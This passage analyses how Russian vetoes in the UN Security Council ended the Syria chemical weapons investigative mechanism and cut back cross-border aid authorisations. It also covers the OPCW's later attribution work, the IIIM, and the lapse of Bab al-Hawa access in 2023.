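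Russia argued that the sponsors wanted a veto more than a renewal. Nebenzia said they had deliberately made Russia use its veto on 24 October, when no vote was needed, and he took the other delegations' prepared statements as a sign that they knew the result in advance. He compared the case against Damascus with American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. He also said Rycroft had admitted that Russia had no place in Syria's political process, but Rycroft had actually said that Russia could not credibly lead it.

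Bolivia made the more careful version of this complaint in October, when Llorentty Solíz asked why members put drafts to a vote knowing they would be vetoed. He said his own no vote was an appeal for unity. The charge fits the October vote fairly well, because the sponsors had time to wait and must have expected a veto, though they also had a reason to publicise Russia's position. In November the charge applied to both sides, because Bolivia itself put the Russian draft to a vote when everyone knew it could not get nine votes.

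Another problem with Bolivia's argument is that a government content to see the JIM close only had to prolong the talks until the mandate expired on 17 November. If the sponsors had held back every draft that Russia threatened to veto, the mandate would have lapsed without Russia having to vote against it. The October vote may have damaged the talks, but it is unlikely to have prevented the JIM's renewal, since Russia later rejected both a softened text and a neutral one.

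Several members refused to choose between these accounts. Alemu thought it unwise to blame any one state, and Egypt's ambassador said the Council had turned into a "media show". Their frustration with both powers was fair, but only Russia's vote prevented the JIM's renewal.

### What stopped at midnight

Sources give the JIM's last day as either 16 or 17 November 2017. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2319 (2016)* extended the mandate by one year on 17 November 2016, so the date depends on whether one counts the day of adoption. The 17th is the right date, because the UN gave the deadline as midnight that night and the Council treated the mandate as still running when it met at 6.22 p.m. to vote on Japan's draft. At the end of that meeting, the Council's president, Italy's Sebastiano Cardi, noted that a few hours remained, but the Council did not find a solution before the deadline.

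The JIM then lost its authority to investigate who had used chemical weapons, though its six attributions remained on record. Sanders-Zakre expected long delays even if the Council later revived the JIM (*Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, 2017), and Ukraine's ambassador, Volodymyr Yelchenko, said any new effort would have to start from scratch.

Sweden's ambassador, Olof Skoog, told the Council that the OPCW was still examining some 60 alleged cases that it could have referred to the JIM. Far fewer would probably have qualified, since by 2024 the FFM had confirmed or thought likely only about a quarter of the incidents it had reported on. But one case was ready for referral, as the FFM had just reported that sarin was used at Ltamenah, in Hama province, on 30 March 2017, five days before Khan Shaykhun.

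The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council Vetoes are Normalizing Chemical Warfare* (2017) called on the Secretary-General to use his own power to investigate and to enable the JIM's work to continue. That route was doubtful because Syria had joined the Convention. Haley pointed to the UN's human rights commission of inquiry and to the mechanism that the General Assembly had created in December 2016 to collect evidence for prosecutions. She also warned Assad that the United States would strike again, as it had in April, if it had to.

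## 2018 to 2024: attribution moves to bodies that no state can veto

Two months after the JIM closed, Russia asked the Security Council to create a replacement. Chlorine attacks had been reported on 13 and 22 January 2018 in Eastern Ghouta, the besieged opposition area outside Damascus, according to Security Council Report (2018). On 23 January some two dozen governments met in Paris to launch a French partnership to share information about users of chemical weapons and sanction them. Russia called a Council meeting for the same afternoon. According to the UN Security Council record, Nebenzia said the JIM had "fully discredited itself" and offered a draft for a new body. Haley answered that the United States would re-establish the JIM with its original mandate "right now" and would accept nothing less. Britain's delegate suspected that Russia was trying to shift attention to armed groups.

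TASS's *Russia suggests setting up UN Independent Mechanism of Investigation for Syria* reported that the draft proposed a one-year UN investigative mechanism, which was to establish facts "beyond reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use this standard to convict people, but they can summon witnesses and seize documents, which the new investigators could not have done. The Council, not the investigators, would have named a culprit on the basis of those facts, and Russia could have vetoed its decision.

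### Douma and the votes of 10 April 2018

By early April, Douma was the last part of Eastern Ghouta that rebels still held. On the evening of 7 April, rescue workers reported that dozens of people had died there with signs of gas poisoning, many of them in one block of flats. Within a day, the rebels agreed to leave. According to Security Council Report (2018), Russia told the Council on 9 April that no chemical attack had happened and called the reports a provocation meant to justify military intervention.

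The next day the Council voted on three drafts and adopted none. Russia vetoed an American draft for a new investigative body, which got 12 votes in favour. Bolivia also voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's rival draft, a revised version of its January text, got six votes in favour and seven against. Ethiopia, Equatorial Guinea and Kazakhstan voted for both drafts. Russia then offered a short text that only supported the FFM's inquiry in Douma, which got five of the nine votes it needed. Equatorial Guinea's delegate complained that this text had come too late.

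The law blog *Derecho Internacional CR* reprinted both of the longer drafts in *Syria and Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* (2018). Each would have created a body for one year, under terms of reference that the Secretary-General would propose within 30 days. The American body would have taken over the JIM's task and chosen for itself which sites to visit. The Russian draft kept the January draft's standard of proof and left attribution to the Council. It also required the Council to endorse the staff and repeated Russia's November 2017 demand that investigators withhold findings made without a site visit.

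According to the UN's *Following Three Draft Texts on Chemical Weapons Attack in Syria*, Haley said Russia wanted to choose the investigators and review their findings before publication. She was mostly right about the investigators, because Russia could have vetoed the Council's endorsement of them. She overstated the claim about the findings, because the Russian draft had the Council assess them but did not require its approval before publication.

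The American draft's terms of reference needed the Council's authorisation, so Russia could veto them. The draft's supporters passed over this weakness, though the Dutch ambassador, Karel van Oosterom, objected that Russia's terms of reference would be subject to Russia's veto. Russia could have let the American draft pass and then blocked the terms of reference a month later, or closed the body after a year as it had closed the JIM.

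Nebenzia told the Council that the sponsors expected their draft to fail and wanted the failure as a pretext for using force. On the night of 13 April the United States, Britain and France fired more than a hundred missiles at Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. An FFM team was just arriving in Damascus, and it did not reach the scene in Douma until 21 April. Nebenzia was right that the proposed investigation had little bearing on the strikes, because a new body would have needed months to name anyone responsible. But the veto also made the strikes easier to defend, because the three governments would have struggled to justify bombing Syria days after the whole Council had agreed to investigate.

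Britain justified the strikes by claiming a right of humanitarian intervention, which most governments do not accept as an exception to the Charter's ban on force. France said the Charter was not designed to protect criminals. Only Bolivia, China and Russia voted for a Russian draft condemning the strikes as aggression, according to Security Council Report. Secretary-General Guterres had written to members on 11 April expressing "deep disappointment" and offering to help design a new mechanism. Sweden proposed accepting his offer, but members did not engage seriously with its text.

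### The Convention's members take over

Britain had its own reason to look beyond the Security Council. In March 2018 someone used a nerve agent in Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it and could veto any Council action on that case too. At the end of May, Britain and ten other countries requested a special session of the OPCW's Conference. Such a request needs the support of a third of the members, and Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that more than 64 had approved it by early June.

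On 26 June, 152 of the OPCW's 193 members met in The Hague. Opponents contested the agenda and lost by 98 votes to nine. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), Britain and 30 co-sponsors proposed that the organisation's own staff, the Technical Secretariat, should identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and none got more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their own draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the main vote.

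The British draft passed on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, above the 71 votes needed for a two-thirds majority. According to McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons* in SIPRI's yearbook, 26 members abstained. Had abstentions counted, the draft would have failed with 62 per cent in favour. The 24 opponents included India, South Africa, the Philippines, Botswana, Namibia and Uganda, which are not among Russia's usual allies. But with 82 votes in favour, blocking the draft would have taken 42 votes against.

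The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) covers every case in which the FFM found that chemical weapons had been used or probably used, except those the JIM had already decided. It sets no end date, so stopping the attribution work would take a new decision with a two-thirds majority. It also allows the OPCW, if asked, to help any member identify those responsible for an attack on its territory.

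### Did the Conference have the power?

The sponsors based their legal case on the existing Convention. Article VIII lets the Conference take decisions on any matter related to the Convention and require the Secretariat to carry them out. The decision also closely follows the Convention's rule that inspectors report clues to a weapon's origin. It instructs the Secretariat to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

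Kalamanov (2018), the head of Russia's delegation, argued in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that no OPCW organ had a mandate to attribute violations, and that members could grant one only by amending the Convention under Article XV. He added that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is an important part of that power. He also said the Conference had no right to judge the work of the JIM, which had not reported to it. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Al-Sabbagh (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*, called the decision politicised and without legal basis. Iran argued much the same.

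Russia's argument that attribution required a treaty amendment has some merit. In 2015 Russia and the Western powers all acted as if the OPCW could not attribute attacks, which is why they created the JIM. A duty to report clues about a weapon's origin is also narrower than a duty to identify perpetrators. But under Article XV an amendment fails if one member votes against it, so Russia was in effect asking for a process in which Syria would have had a veto.

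The claim that attribution is a form of coercion is weaker. A finding compels nobody, and the Conference left other bodies to decide on consequences. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which the Secretariat set up to carry out the decision, wrote in its first report that its mandate was to establish facts. It could neither assign criminal responsibility nor make a final finding that a state had broken the treaty (OPCW (2020)). The word for "perpetrators" in the Russian text of the decision can mean "the guilty", and the team explained that it did not use the term in a criminal sense.

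Opponents then contested the funding. In October 2018 a budget for 2019 that included the new work won 27 votes to five in the Executive Council, with eight abstentions, one vote short of the 28 it needed. McLeish describes how the dispute moved to the full Conference in November, where Russia and Iran proposed three amendments and lost each vote. The Conference passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. It rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a proposal by Russia and China for a working group to review how the OPCW should carry out the June decision. The same month, a conference to review the Convention ended without an agreed document. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reported that members could not agree on the wording about the JIM and attribution, and that Syria opposed any reference to the JIM's findings.

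In October 2018 the Dutch government disclosed that on 13 April its agents had caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters, preparing to break into its Wi-Fi. The OPCW was working on both the Salisbury and Douma cases at the time. Russia called the men's visit routine.

### What the IIT found

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work in June 2019 and had published four reports by February 2024. It attributed five attacks to the Syrian air force and one to ISIL.

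| Report | Place and date of attack | Chemical | Party named | Reported victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force | At least 16 affected |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | At least 30 affected |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force | At least 60 affected |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 12 affected |
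| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 43 dead, dozens affected |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | ISIL | 11 affected |

Every finding uses the same standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe". The IIT took this to mean enough reliable and consistent information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that a party was involved. UN commissions of inquiry use the same standard, and the International Criminal Court requires it for an arrest warrant. It is much lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard in Russia's drafts, and in practice it is probably close to the JIM's "sufficient" evidence.

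The team investigated the Ltamenah attacks without visiting Syria. According to OPCW's *IIT Coordinator’s Remarks on the First Report* (2020), it interviewed 20 witnesses in five countries, sent samples to six laboratories and collected more than 10,000 files. Chemists concluded that the sarin came from the same ingredients and production route as Syria's stockpile. Metal fragments most likely came from an M4000, an aerial bomb that only Syria is known to have made. Witness accounts and flight data put an Su-22 over the area at the time of the attacks on both days, and only the Syrian air force flew that type in this war.

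The IIT traced both Su-22 flights to the 50th Brigade at Shayrat, a more precise finding than the JIM's on Khan Shaykhun. The second Ltamenah sarin attack took place five days before Khan Shaykhun and about 15 kilometres away. The Ltamenah attacks make the JIM's conclusion more likely, though they do not prove who bombed Khan Shaykhun. They also make Russia's theory of a staged attack less plausible, because someone would have had to stage the Ltamenah attacks too.

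The team considered whether the evidence had been staged and whether a rogue unit had acted alone, and found nothing to support either possibility. It could not establish who gave the orders, but wrote that attacks of such a strategic nature happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces. This is a reasonable inference about how armies work, but the team had no document or witness to support it.

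Opponents of the IIT were not persuaded, and a letter that the UN (2020) circulated called the team's first conclusions "entirely predictable", given who had set it up and why. The 2024 finding against ISIL is evidence against the idea that the team could only blame Damascus, although by then it had named the government five times and the Marea case was the least disputed of the six. The better reason to trust the reports is that they include enough of the team's reasoning for others to challenge it.

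The OPCW's finding on Douma drew the most serious criticism. The FFM concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used from two gas cylinders. Leaked documents then showed that OPCW inspectors had disagreed. One of them, Ian Henderson, had written that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Russia used the dispute to argue that the organisation had suppressed evidence. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied in 2020 that Henderson and a second former inspector had played limited parts in the investigation and had seen only some of its evidence.

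This answer left the engineering question open, and the OPCW would have done better to address Henderson's argument in public at the time. The IIT returned to the question, and its 2023 report used new analysis of the cylinders and the buildings to conclude that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The IIT also followed up scenarios that Syria and other governments had suggested, and reported finding no concrete information to support them. Critics can fairly say that one part of the OPCW was checking another, a drawback of giving attribution to the organisation that runs the fact-finding.

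### Syria loses its vote

Guterres forwarded the IIT's first report to the Security Council in the UN's *Letter dated 15 April 2020 from the Secretary-General* (2020), but the Council took no binding measures on the team's findings. The OPCW's Executive Council, where no state has a veto, did act. On 9 July 2020 it called on Syria to declare, within 90 days, the places where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, and to declare everything else it still held. According to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*, the vote was 29 to three with nine abstentions, one vote more than necessary. The article notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

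Syria let the deadline pass without taking any of the required steps. On 21 April 2021, nine days after the report on Saraqib, the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights under Article XII, which allows it to restrict a member's rights until that member complies. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference, stand for the Executive Council or hold any office in the organisation. It remained a party to the treaty, bound by all its obligations, and regained these rights only after Assad's fall.

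No member had lost its rights in this way before. The loss had little practical effect on Assad, since Syria's single vote had never decided anything in The Hague. The same article lets the Conference recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, but these would not have been binding, and Russia could still veto sanctions in the Security Council. Governments that wanted to punish Assad's officials had to use their own sanctions or courts.

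### The General Assembly's route

The International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), a UN body older than the IIT, collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes committed by any side in Syria since March 2011. It prepares case files for national or international courts that have jurisdiction, but cannot prosecute anyone itself. The General Assembly created it on an initiative led by Liechtenstein, voting 105 to 15 with 52 abstentions on 21 December 2016, as eastern Aleppo fell. Its mandate covers torture, detention and unlawful attacks as well as chemical weapons.

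Russia objected that the Assembly had gone beyond its powers, because the Charter leaves enforcement to the Security Council and only a state can investigate crimes on its territory. Supporters answered that the Assembly was only creating a body to assemble evidence, and that no state had a duty to cooperate with it. The answer is sound, but the lack of such a duty is also the IIIM's main weakness, since it has had to depend on what governments, refugees and private organisations chose to give it. Its mandate has no end date for Russia to exploit. The IIIM's tenth report to the Assembly, covering the year to January 2024, warned of an increasingly strained funding situation (IIIM, *Reports to General Assembly*).

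Requests for the IIIM's help still grew, reaching 544 from 17 jurisdictions by 31 January 2026 (IIIM (2026)). In *Statement by Mr. Robert Petit*, the IIIM's head said it was preparing two case files on unlawful attacks, one on the sarin attacks of March and April 2017, including the attack on Khan Shaykhun. He described the files as meeting the standards of international criminal law, which are higher than those the investigating bodies had used.

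Courts could act without the Security Council, but slowly and within legal limits. In November 2023, French judges issued arrest warrants for Assad and three others over the 2013 attack on Ghouta. France's highest court annulled Assad's warrant in July 2025 because he was a sitting head of state when the judges issued it.

The June 2018 decision ordered the OPCW's staff to preserve their information and give it to the IIIM. This secured the FFM's samples, interviews and laboratory results, on which the JIM had based its cases. It is less clear what happened to the material the JIM produced itself, such as its interview with the Syrian pilot and the studies it commissioned from forensic institutes. The decision does not mention this material, and the OPCW was only one of the JIM's two parent bodies. Petit said the IIIM builds on the work of the JIM, the FFM and the IIT, so at least the JIM's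 findings remained in use.

### What ending the JIM cost

The most measurable effect of the JIM's closure was a delay of almost 29 months between its last day and the IIT's first report. The Convention's members took seven months to decide on a replacement, the OPCW took about a year to set it up, and the team took most of another year to finish its first three cases. A JIM renewed for a year in November 2017 could have started immediately on the sarin attack at Ltamenah on 30 March 2017. By June 2018 the FFM had also confirmed the two other attacks at Ltamenah and the one at Saraqib. The JIM had restarted slowly after its 2016 renewal, so it might not have finished all four cases, but it would probably have named a perpetrator for at least the 30 March attack well before 2020.

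The vetoes explain only part of the delay in attributing the Douma attack. The FFM took almost 11 months to report on the attack, and a JIM renewed for one year would have expired before then. It would have needed another renewal, which Russia could also have vetoed.

The loss of access to Syria was more serious. Syria had let JIM staff work in Damascus and at Shayrat in 2017. The IIT repeatedly asked to enter Syria and offered to meet its officials anywhere, but Syria refused, although resolution 2118 obliged it to cooperate. The IIT drew no conclusion about guilt from the refusal. One likely reason Syria treated the two bodies differently is that Russia had voted for the JIM, so shutting the JIM out would have embarrassed Syria's main ally, whereas Russia called the IIT illegitimate. Moving attribution to The Hague protected it from a veto but also removed any pressure that Russia might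 have put on Syria to cooperate.

It is much harder to say whether the JIM's end led to more chemical attacks, because the available counts differ widely. Human Rights Watch listed 85 attacks between August 2013 and February 2018. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted 336 over the whole war and attributed about 98 per cent to the government. They accepted local reports of many small chlorine attacks that no international inspector examined.

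The FFM's list is shorter but more carefully checked. Of the 20 attacks it had confirmed or thought likely by April 2024, 18 took place in the roughly 43 months before the JIM closed, or about one every two and a half months. The other two, at Saraqib and Douma, came in the five months after it closed, about the same rate. Douma is the latest attack on the list, although the United States accused Syria of using chlorine again in Latakia province in May 2019.

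These figures show no lasting increase in attacks, but they cannot show that the JIM's end was harmless either. Two attacks are too few to measure a change in rate. The government was also assaulting Eastern Ghouta in the winter of 2018, and Schneider and Lütkefend argue that it used chlorine as part of its wider bombardment of opposition areas. If so, attacks would have risen and fallen with its offensives whatever the Security Council did. After Douma, Western missiles hit Syrian sites, the government retook most of the remaining rebel enclaves, and the Convention's members created a new investigator. Each of these could have reduced attacks, and the loss of rebel territory also left fewer doctors and activists free to report them.

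There is little evidence from before November 2017 that the JIM was a strong deterrent. The sarin attacks at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun took place during its mandate, months after it first blamed Syrian forces for chemical attacks and shortly after Russia and China vetoed the only sanctions proposed in response to its findings.

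## 2014 to 2023: vetoes shrink and then end the authorisation for cross-border aid

While the Security Council argued over investigators, it also had to keep renewing its permission for UN aid convoys to enter Syria without the government's consent. This cross-border authorisation lasted nine years, compared with a little over two for the JIM. Russia used its veto, at first together with China, to reduce the authorisation in stages and then to end it in July 2023.

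### Why the Council dispensed with consent

In resolution 2139 of February 2014, the Council demanded that all sides in Syria let aid through quickly and safely. Syria still refused to consent to cross-border aid (American Society of International Law, 2014). By July the UN counted 10.8 million people in need. According to the United Nations' *With Millions of Syrians in Need, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2165 (2014)* (2014), Australia's ambassador told the Council that aid was reaching only 1 per cent of people in hard-to-reach areas. Luxembourg's ambassador accused the Syrian authorities of confiscating supplies meant for opposition areas.

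Australia, Jordan and Luxembourg wrote a new resolution, and all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for it on 14 July 2014. *Resolution 2165 (2014)* allowed UN agencies and their partners to use four more border crossings: Bab al-Salam and Bab al-Hawa from Turkey, Al Yarubiyah from Iraq and Al-Ramtha from Jordan. The UN had to notify the Syrian authorities but did not need their permission. The same terms applied to "cross-line" aid, which travels from government territory across the front lines.

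The preamble included the Secretary-General's view that a government breaks international humanitarian law if it arbitrarily withholds consent to open crossings. It also described the humanitarian situation as a threat to peace in the region and restated that states must carry out the Council's decisions. The text did not mention Chapter VII because Russia had made clear that it would block one that did (The Moscow Times, 2014). Russia's ambassador, Churkin, said he was satisfied that the plan respected Syrian sovereignty and contained no automatic mechanism for the use of force. A month earlier, Syria had warned that it would consider deliveries into opposition areas without its consent an attack, according to The Jordan Times. Russia's vote for the deliveries made it hard for Syria to act on that threat.

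UN monitors worked in the neighbouring countries with those countries' consent. They watched staff load each consignment at UN facilities, and checked it again if customs officers opened it, to confirm that the cargo was humanitarian. Their task under the resolution ended at the border, so they could not confirm who received the aid. The authorisation and the monitoring would expire after 180 days unless the Council renewed them.

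The American ambassador, Power, expected the resolution to bring aid to up to 2 million more people. By July 2023 trucks were carrying supplies for about 2.7 million people a month through Bab al-Hawa, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to reach consensus on Syria aid lifeline*. About 4.1 million people in the north-west needed help. Speakers in the General Assembly that month said the crossing carried 85 per cent of aid. The United Nations' *In Meeting Following Russian Federation’s Veto of Cross-Border Aid Text* describes this in one place as a share of aid to the whole country, but Estonia's delegate applied it to the north-west. Estonia's version is more plausible, because UN agencies also ran large programmes from Damascus.

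### From four crossings to none

The table shows each decision, with votes for, votes against and abstentions. It draws mainly on Security Council Report's *August 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) and *August 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023).

| Adopted | Resolution | Crossings | Length | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2014 | 2165 | Bab al-Salam, Bab al-Hawa, Al Yarubiyah, Al-Ramtha | 180 days | 15–0–0 |
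| December 2014 | 2191 | Same four | 12 months | 15–0–0 |
| December 2015 | 2258 | Same four | 12 months | 15–0–0 |
| December 2016 | 2332 | Same four | 12 months | 15–0–0 |
| December 2017 | 2393 | Same four | 12 months | 12–0–3 |
| December 2018 | 2449 | Same four | 12 months | 13–0–2 |
| 10 January 2020 | 2504 | Bab al-Salam, Bab al-Hawa | 6 months | 11–0–4 |
| 11 July 2020 | 2533 | Bab al-Hawa | 12 months | 12–0–3 |
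| 9 July 2021 | 2585 | Bab al-Hawa | 6 months, then 6 more after a UN report | 15–0–0 |
| 12 July 2022 | 2642 | Bab al-Hawa | 6 months | 12–0–3 |
| 9 January 2023 | 2672 | Bab al-Hawa | 6 months | 15–0–0 |
| July 2023 | None | None | Lapsed on 10 July | |

Russia and China began abstaining on renewals of the cross-border aid authorisation in December 2017, a month after Russia ended the JIM. From December 2019 Russia vetoed five renewals, each time proposing a narrower draft of its own. The next table compares the rival drafts, using vote counts from SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025).

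| Vetoed draft | Vote | Vetoed by | Russia's draft | Vote | Adopted next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Dec 2019: three crossings, 12 months | 13–2–0 | Russia, China | Two crossings, 6 months | 5–6–4 | Two crossings, 6 months |
| 7 July 2020: two crossings, 12 months | 13–2–0 | Russia, China | One crossing, 6 months | 4–7–4 | Nothing yet |
| 10 July 2020: two crossings, 6 months | 13–2–0 | Russia, China | One crossing, 12 months | 4–7–4 | One crossing, 12 months |
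| 8 July 2022: one crossing, 12 months | 13–1–1 | Russia | One crossing, 6 months | 2–3–10 | One crossing, 6 months |
| 11 July 2023: one crossing, 9 months | 13–1–1 | Russia | One crossing, 6 months | 2–3–10 | Nothing |

By December 2019 the sponsors, Belgium, Germany and Kuwait, had given up the Al-Ramtha crossing, which mattered less after the government retook the south in 2018. They wanted to keep Al Yarubiyah, the route from Iraq into the Kurdish-held north-east, but after the vetoes the Council dropped it too, on the day the mandate expired. The United States and Britain abstained, and Washington called the result "wholly inadequate".

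The following summer, Belgium and Germany asked the Council to reauthorise the Al Yarubiyah crossing because of the pandemic. Russia first proposed closing Bab al-Salam as well. Belgium and Germany dropped Al Yarubiyah and then halved the renewal period in their draft, but Russia and China vetoed both versions. Because of the pandemic, members voted in writing and had up to 24 hours for each vote, so each failed draft left less time before the authorisation expired. On the last evening, Belgium and Germany suggested keeping Bab al-Salam for just three months, but Russia refused and the sponsors dropped the crossing. On 11 July, less than a day after the authorisation expired, the Council renewed it for Bab al-Hawa alone.

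The Security Council renewed the authorisation in July 2021 without a veto. Resolution 2585 allowed six months and then six more, subject to a report from the Secretary-General, so one side could call it a one-year renewal and the other could point to the condition. Security Council Report's *August 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021) quotes one member as saying that "every country got something it wanted in the end".

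A year later Ireland and Norway proposed that the second six months should follow automatically unless the Council decided otherwise, so Russia would have needed nine votes to stop the aid halfway. Russia insisted on a new resolution after six months and vetoed the draft, while China abstained. The authorisation lapsed for two days before the Council accepted Russia's terms, with France, Britain and the United States abstaining.

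### The advantage of being able to live with a lapse

A mandate with an end date lapses unless it is renewed, so the members who most want the operation lose the most if talks fail. Suppose a majority prefers a twelve-month renewal but would accept six months rather than a lapse, while a permanent member prefers six months but would accept a lapse rather than twelve months. The permanent member can veto the twelve-month text, and the majority will then vote for six months.

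In January 2020, July 2020 and July 2022, the Council renewed the authorisation with the same crossings and duration as a Russian draft that had just failed. The Russian drafts had received five, four and two votes, while the resolutions that passed on similar terms received 11 or 12. But in July 2020 other members rejected Russia's request for reports on the humanitarian effects of sanctions, and amendments from Russia on cross-line aid and from China on the pandemic each got eight votes, one short of the nine needed.

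Russia's leverage depended on other Council members believing that it would let the mandate expire, and for years this was uncertain. Security Council Report thought that keeping the Bab al-Hawa crossing open suited both Russia and Syria. One likely reason is that closing it might have driven refugees towards Turkey, whose cooperation Russia valued. Diplomats had come to treat a Russian veto as a stage in the negotiations, after which both sides would produce new drafts.

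By July 2023, Russia had less to lose if the mandate lapsed. After the February earthquakes, Assad had opened two crossings from Turkey, Bab al-Salam and Al-Ra'ee, to UN aid, and he later extended this to 13 August. Most aid still went through Bab al-Hawa, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *UNSC Fails to Renew Bab Al-Hawa Crossing Access*. But aid could now enter the north-west with Syria's consent, and Arab governments were restoring ties with Assad. Without the mandate, Syria would control whether aid could cross, and would not necessarily be blamed for cutting it off completely.

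Switzerland and Brazil, which drafted the resolution, first proposed a twelve-month renewal. African members and the United Arab Emirates proposed nine months, and all ten elected members agreed. On 10 July the Emirates also passed on terms from Russia and Syria for a six-month renewal, with three more months if Syria consented in writing. Switzerland and Brazil left these terms out of their draft because they expected most members to reject them. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that if the Council did not pass his six-month draft, the mechanism could "as well shut down". According to PBS's *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey after Security Council fails*, he also ruled out a technical rollover.

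France, Britain and the United States voted against the Russian draft, and the ten elected members abstained. France's ambassador argued that a six-month renewal would leave aid workers facing uncertainty in winter. This was a fair concern, but the Council had accepted a January end date only a year earlier. Refusing another six-month renewal made sense only if Russia was going to resume negotiations, and the supporters of a longer renewal seem to have expected that it would. Russia's veto ended the mandate, but the other members could probably have kept the crossing open for another six months by accepting Russia's terms.

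The JIM could not be scaled down in the way cross-border aid was. Russia's rival draft on the JIM had failed by the same vote as its two aid drafts of July 2020. In 2020 the sponsors of the aid resolution accepted Russia's main terms the next day, because one crossing could still supply a great many people. In 2017 the sponsors of the JIM's renewal preferred closure to a JIM that had to withhold its findings whenever it could not visit a site. Negotiators can compromise more easily on months and crossings than on an investigator's right to name a culprit. Either mandate could have been extended for a shorter period, but Russia vetoed even 30 more days of the JIM. It had some interest in aid continuing but little in further findings against its ally.

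### What ended in July 2023

The Council's permission for the UN to use Bab al-Hawa without Syria's consent ran out on 10 July, and UN monitoring there ended with it. On 13 July Syria's ambassador, Bassam Sabbagh, told the Council that Syria would let the UN use the crossing for six months. In his letter he asked the UN not to communicate with groups that Syria called terrorist, and to have the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise aid distribution.

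OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, replied that Syria's permission could be a lawful basis for deliveries but that the conditions were unacceptable. UN staff had to talk to whoever controlled an area, and neither Red Cross organisation was present in the north-west. According to the United Nations, Syria later told the Council that it had set no conditions, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the letter. In August the UN and Syria reached an understanding that left the UN free to deal with all parties, and UN trucks began using Bab al-Hawa again on 19 September.

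The crossing was therefore closed to UN convoys for about ten weeks, although some aid continued through the two crossings Syria had opened after the earthquakes. The closure's effect on people in need is hard to separate from that of a funding shortage. In July 2023 the World Food Programme stopped helping 2.5 million of the 5.5 million people it had been feeding across Syria, and in January 2024 it ended its general food distributions there, both for lack of funds. Relying on Syrian consent more clearly made aid less predictable. Agencies had to plan around six-month permissions from a government at war with the people who controlled the area, and that government could withdraw its consent without a Security Council vote.

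Members also disagreed about how much had lapsed. Russia argued that the Council no longer had any basis for monthly briefings and reports on aid to Syria. Other members replied that only the cross-border provisions had an end date. The original text of resolution 2165 supports their reading, because it set an expiry date only for the crossings and the monitors.

### Whether the UN needed permission at all

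In April 2014 a group of prominent international lawyers argued in a letter to *The Guardian* that the UN could lawfully deliver aid across the border without the Council's approval. Their main point was that a government may refuse impartial aid only for valid reasons, such as military necessity, and Syria was refusing it arbitrarily. Others cite the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in *Nicaragua v. United States* that strictly humanitarian aid is not unlawful intervention. Private aid organisations had already been crossing from Turkey without Syria's consent since early in the war.

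The argument is weakest in moving from Syria's breach to the UN's right to enter. A government that wrongly refuses aid has broken the law, but it does not clearly follow that an organisation of states may then cross its border without consent, and no court has settled the question. The UN's lawyers took the cautious view that its agencies needed either Syria's consent or a Security Council decision. In line with this view, OCHA's reply in July 2023 treated Syria's letter as a possible legal basis for resuming deliveries.

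If the lawyers were right, the Council's authorisation gave UN agencies political cover and reassured donors, but was not strictly necessary. After relying on the Council's permission for nine years, however, the UN found it harder to claim that it could deliver cross-border aid without it, which gave Russia's veto more force than the law may have required.

### Russia's and China's case

Russia and China argued that the 2014 measure was exceptional and temporary. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told the General Assembly that Syria was the only country where aid crossed the border on the Council's authority instead of the government's. Russia wanted to close the crossings gradually and deliver aid from government territory. China shared this aim but was more flexible. In 2023 China told other members that a twelve-month renewal would need stronger wording on aid sent across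 front lines and on "early recovery" work, such as repairing basic services. It abstained on the nine-month text.

The Dutch delegate replied that the issue was access to people in need, not sovereignty, and that cross-line convoys could not bring enough aid to the north-west. Those convoys would also have let a government that had obstructed aid to its opponents control the shipments. China and Russia reasonably blamed the armed groups in the north-west for blocking deliveries from the government side. That was a reason to press those groups, but closing the Turkish route would have punished the civilians living under them.

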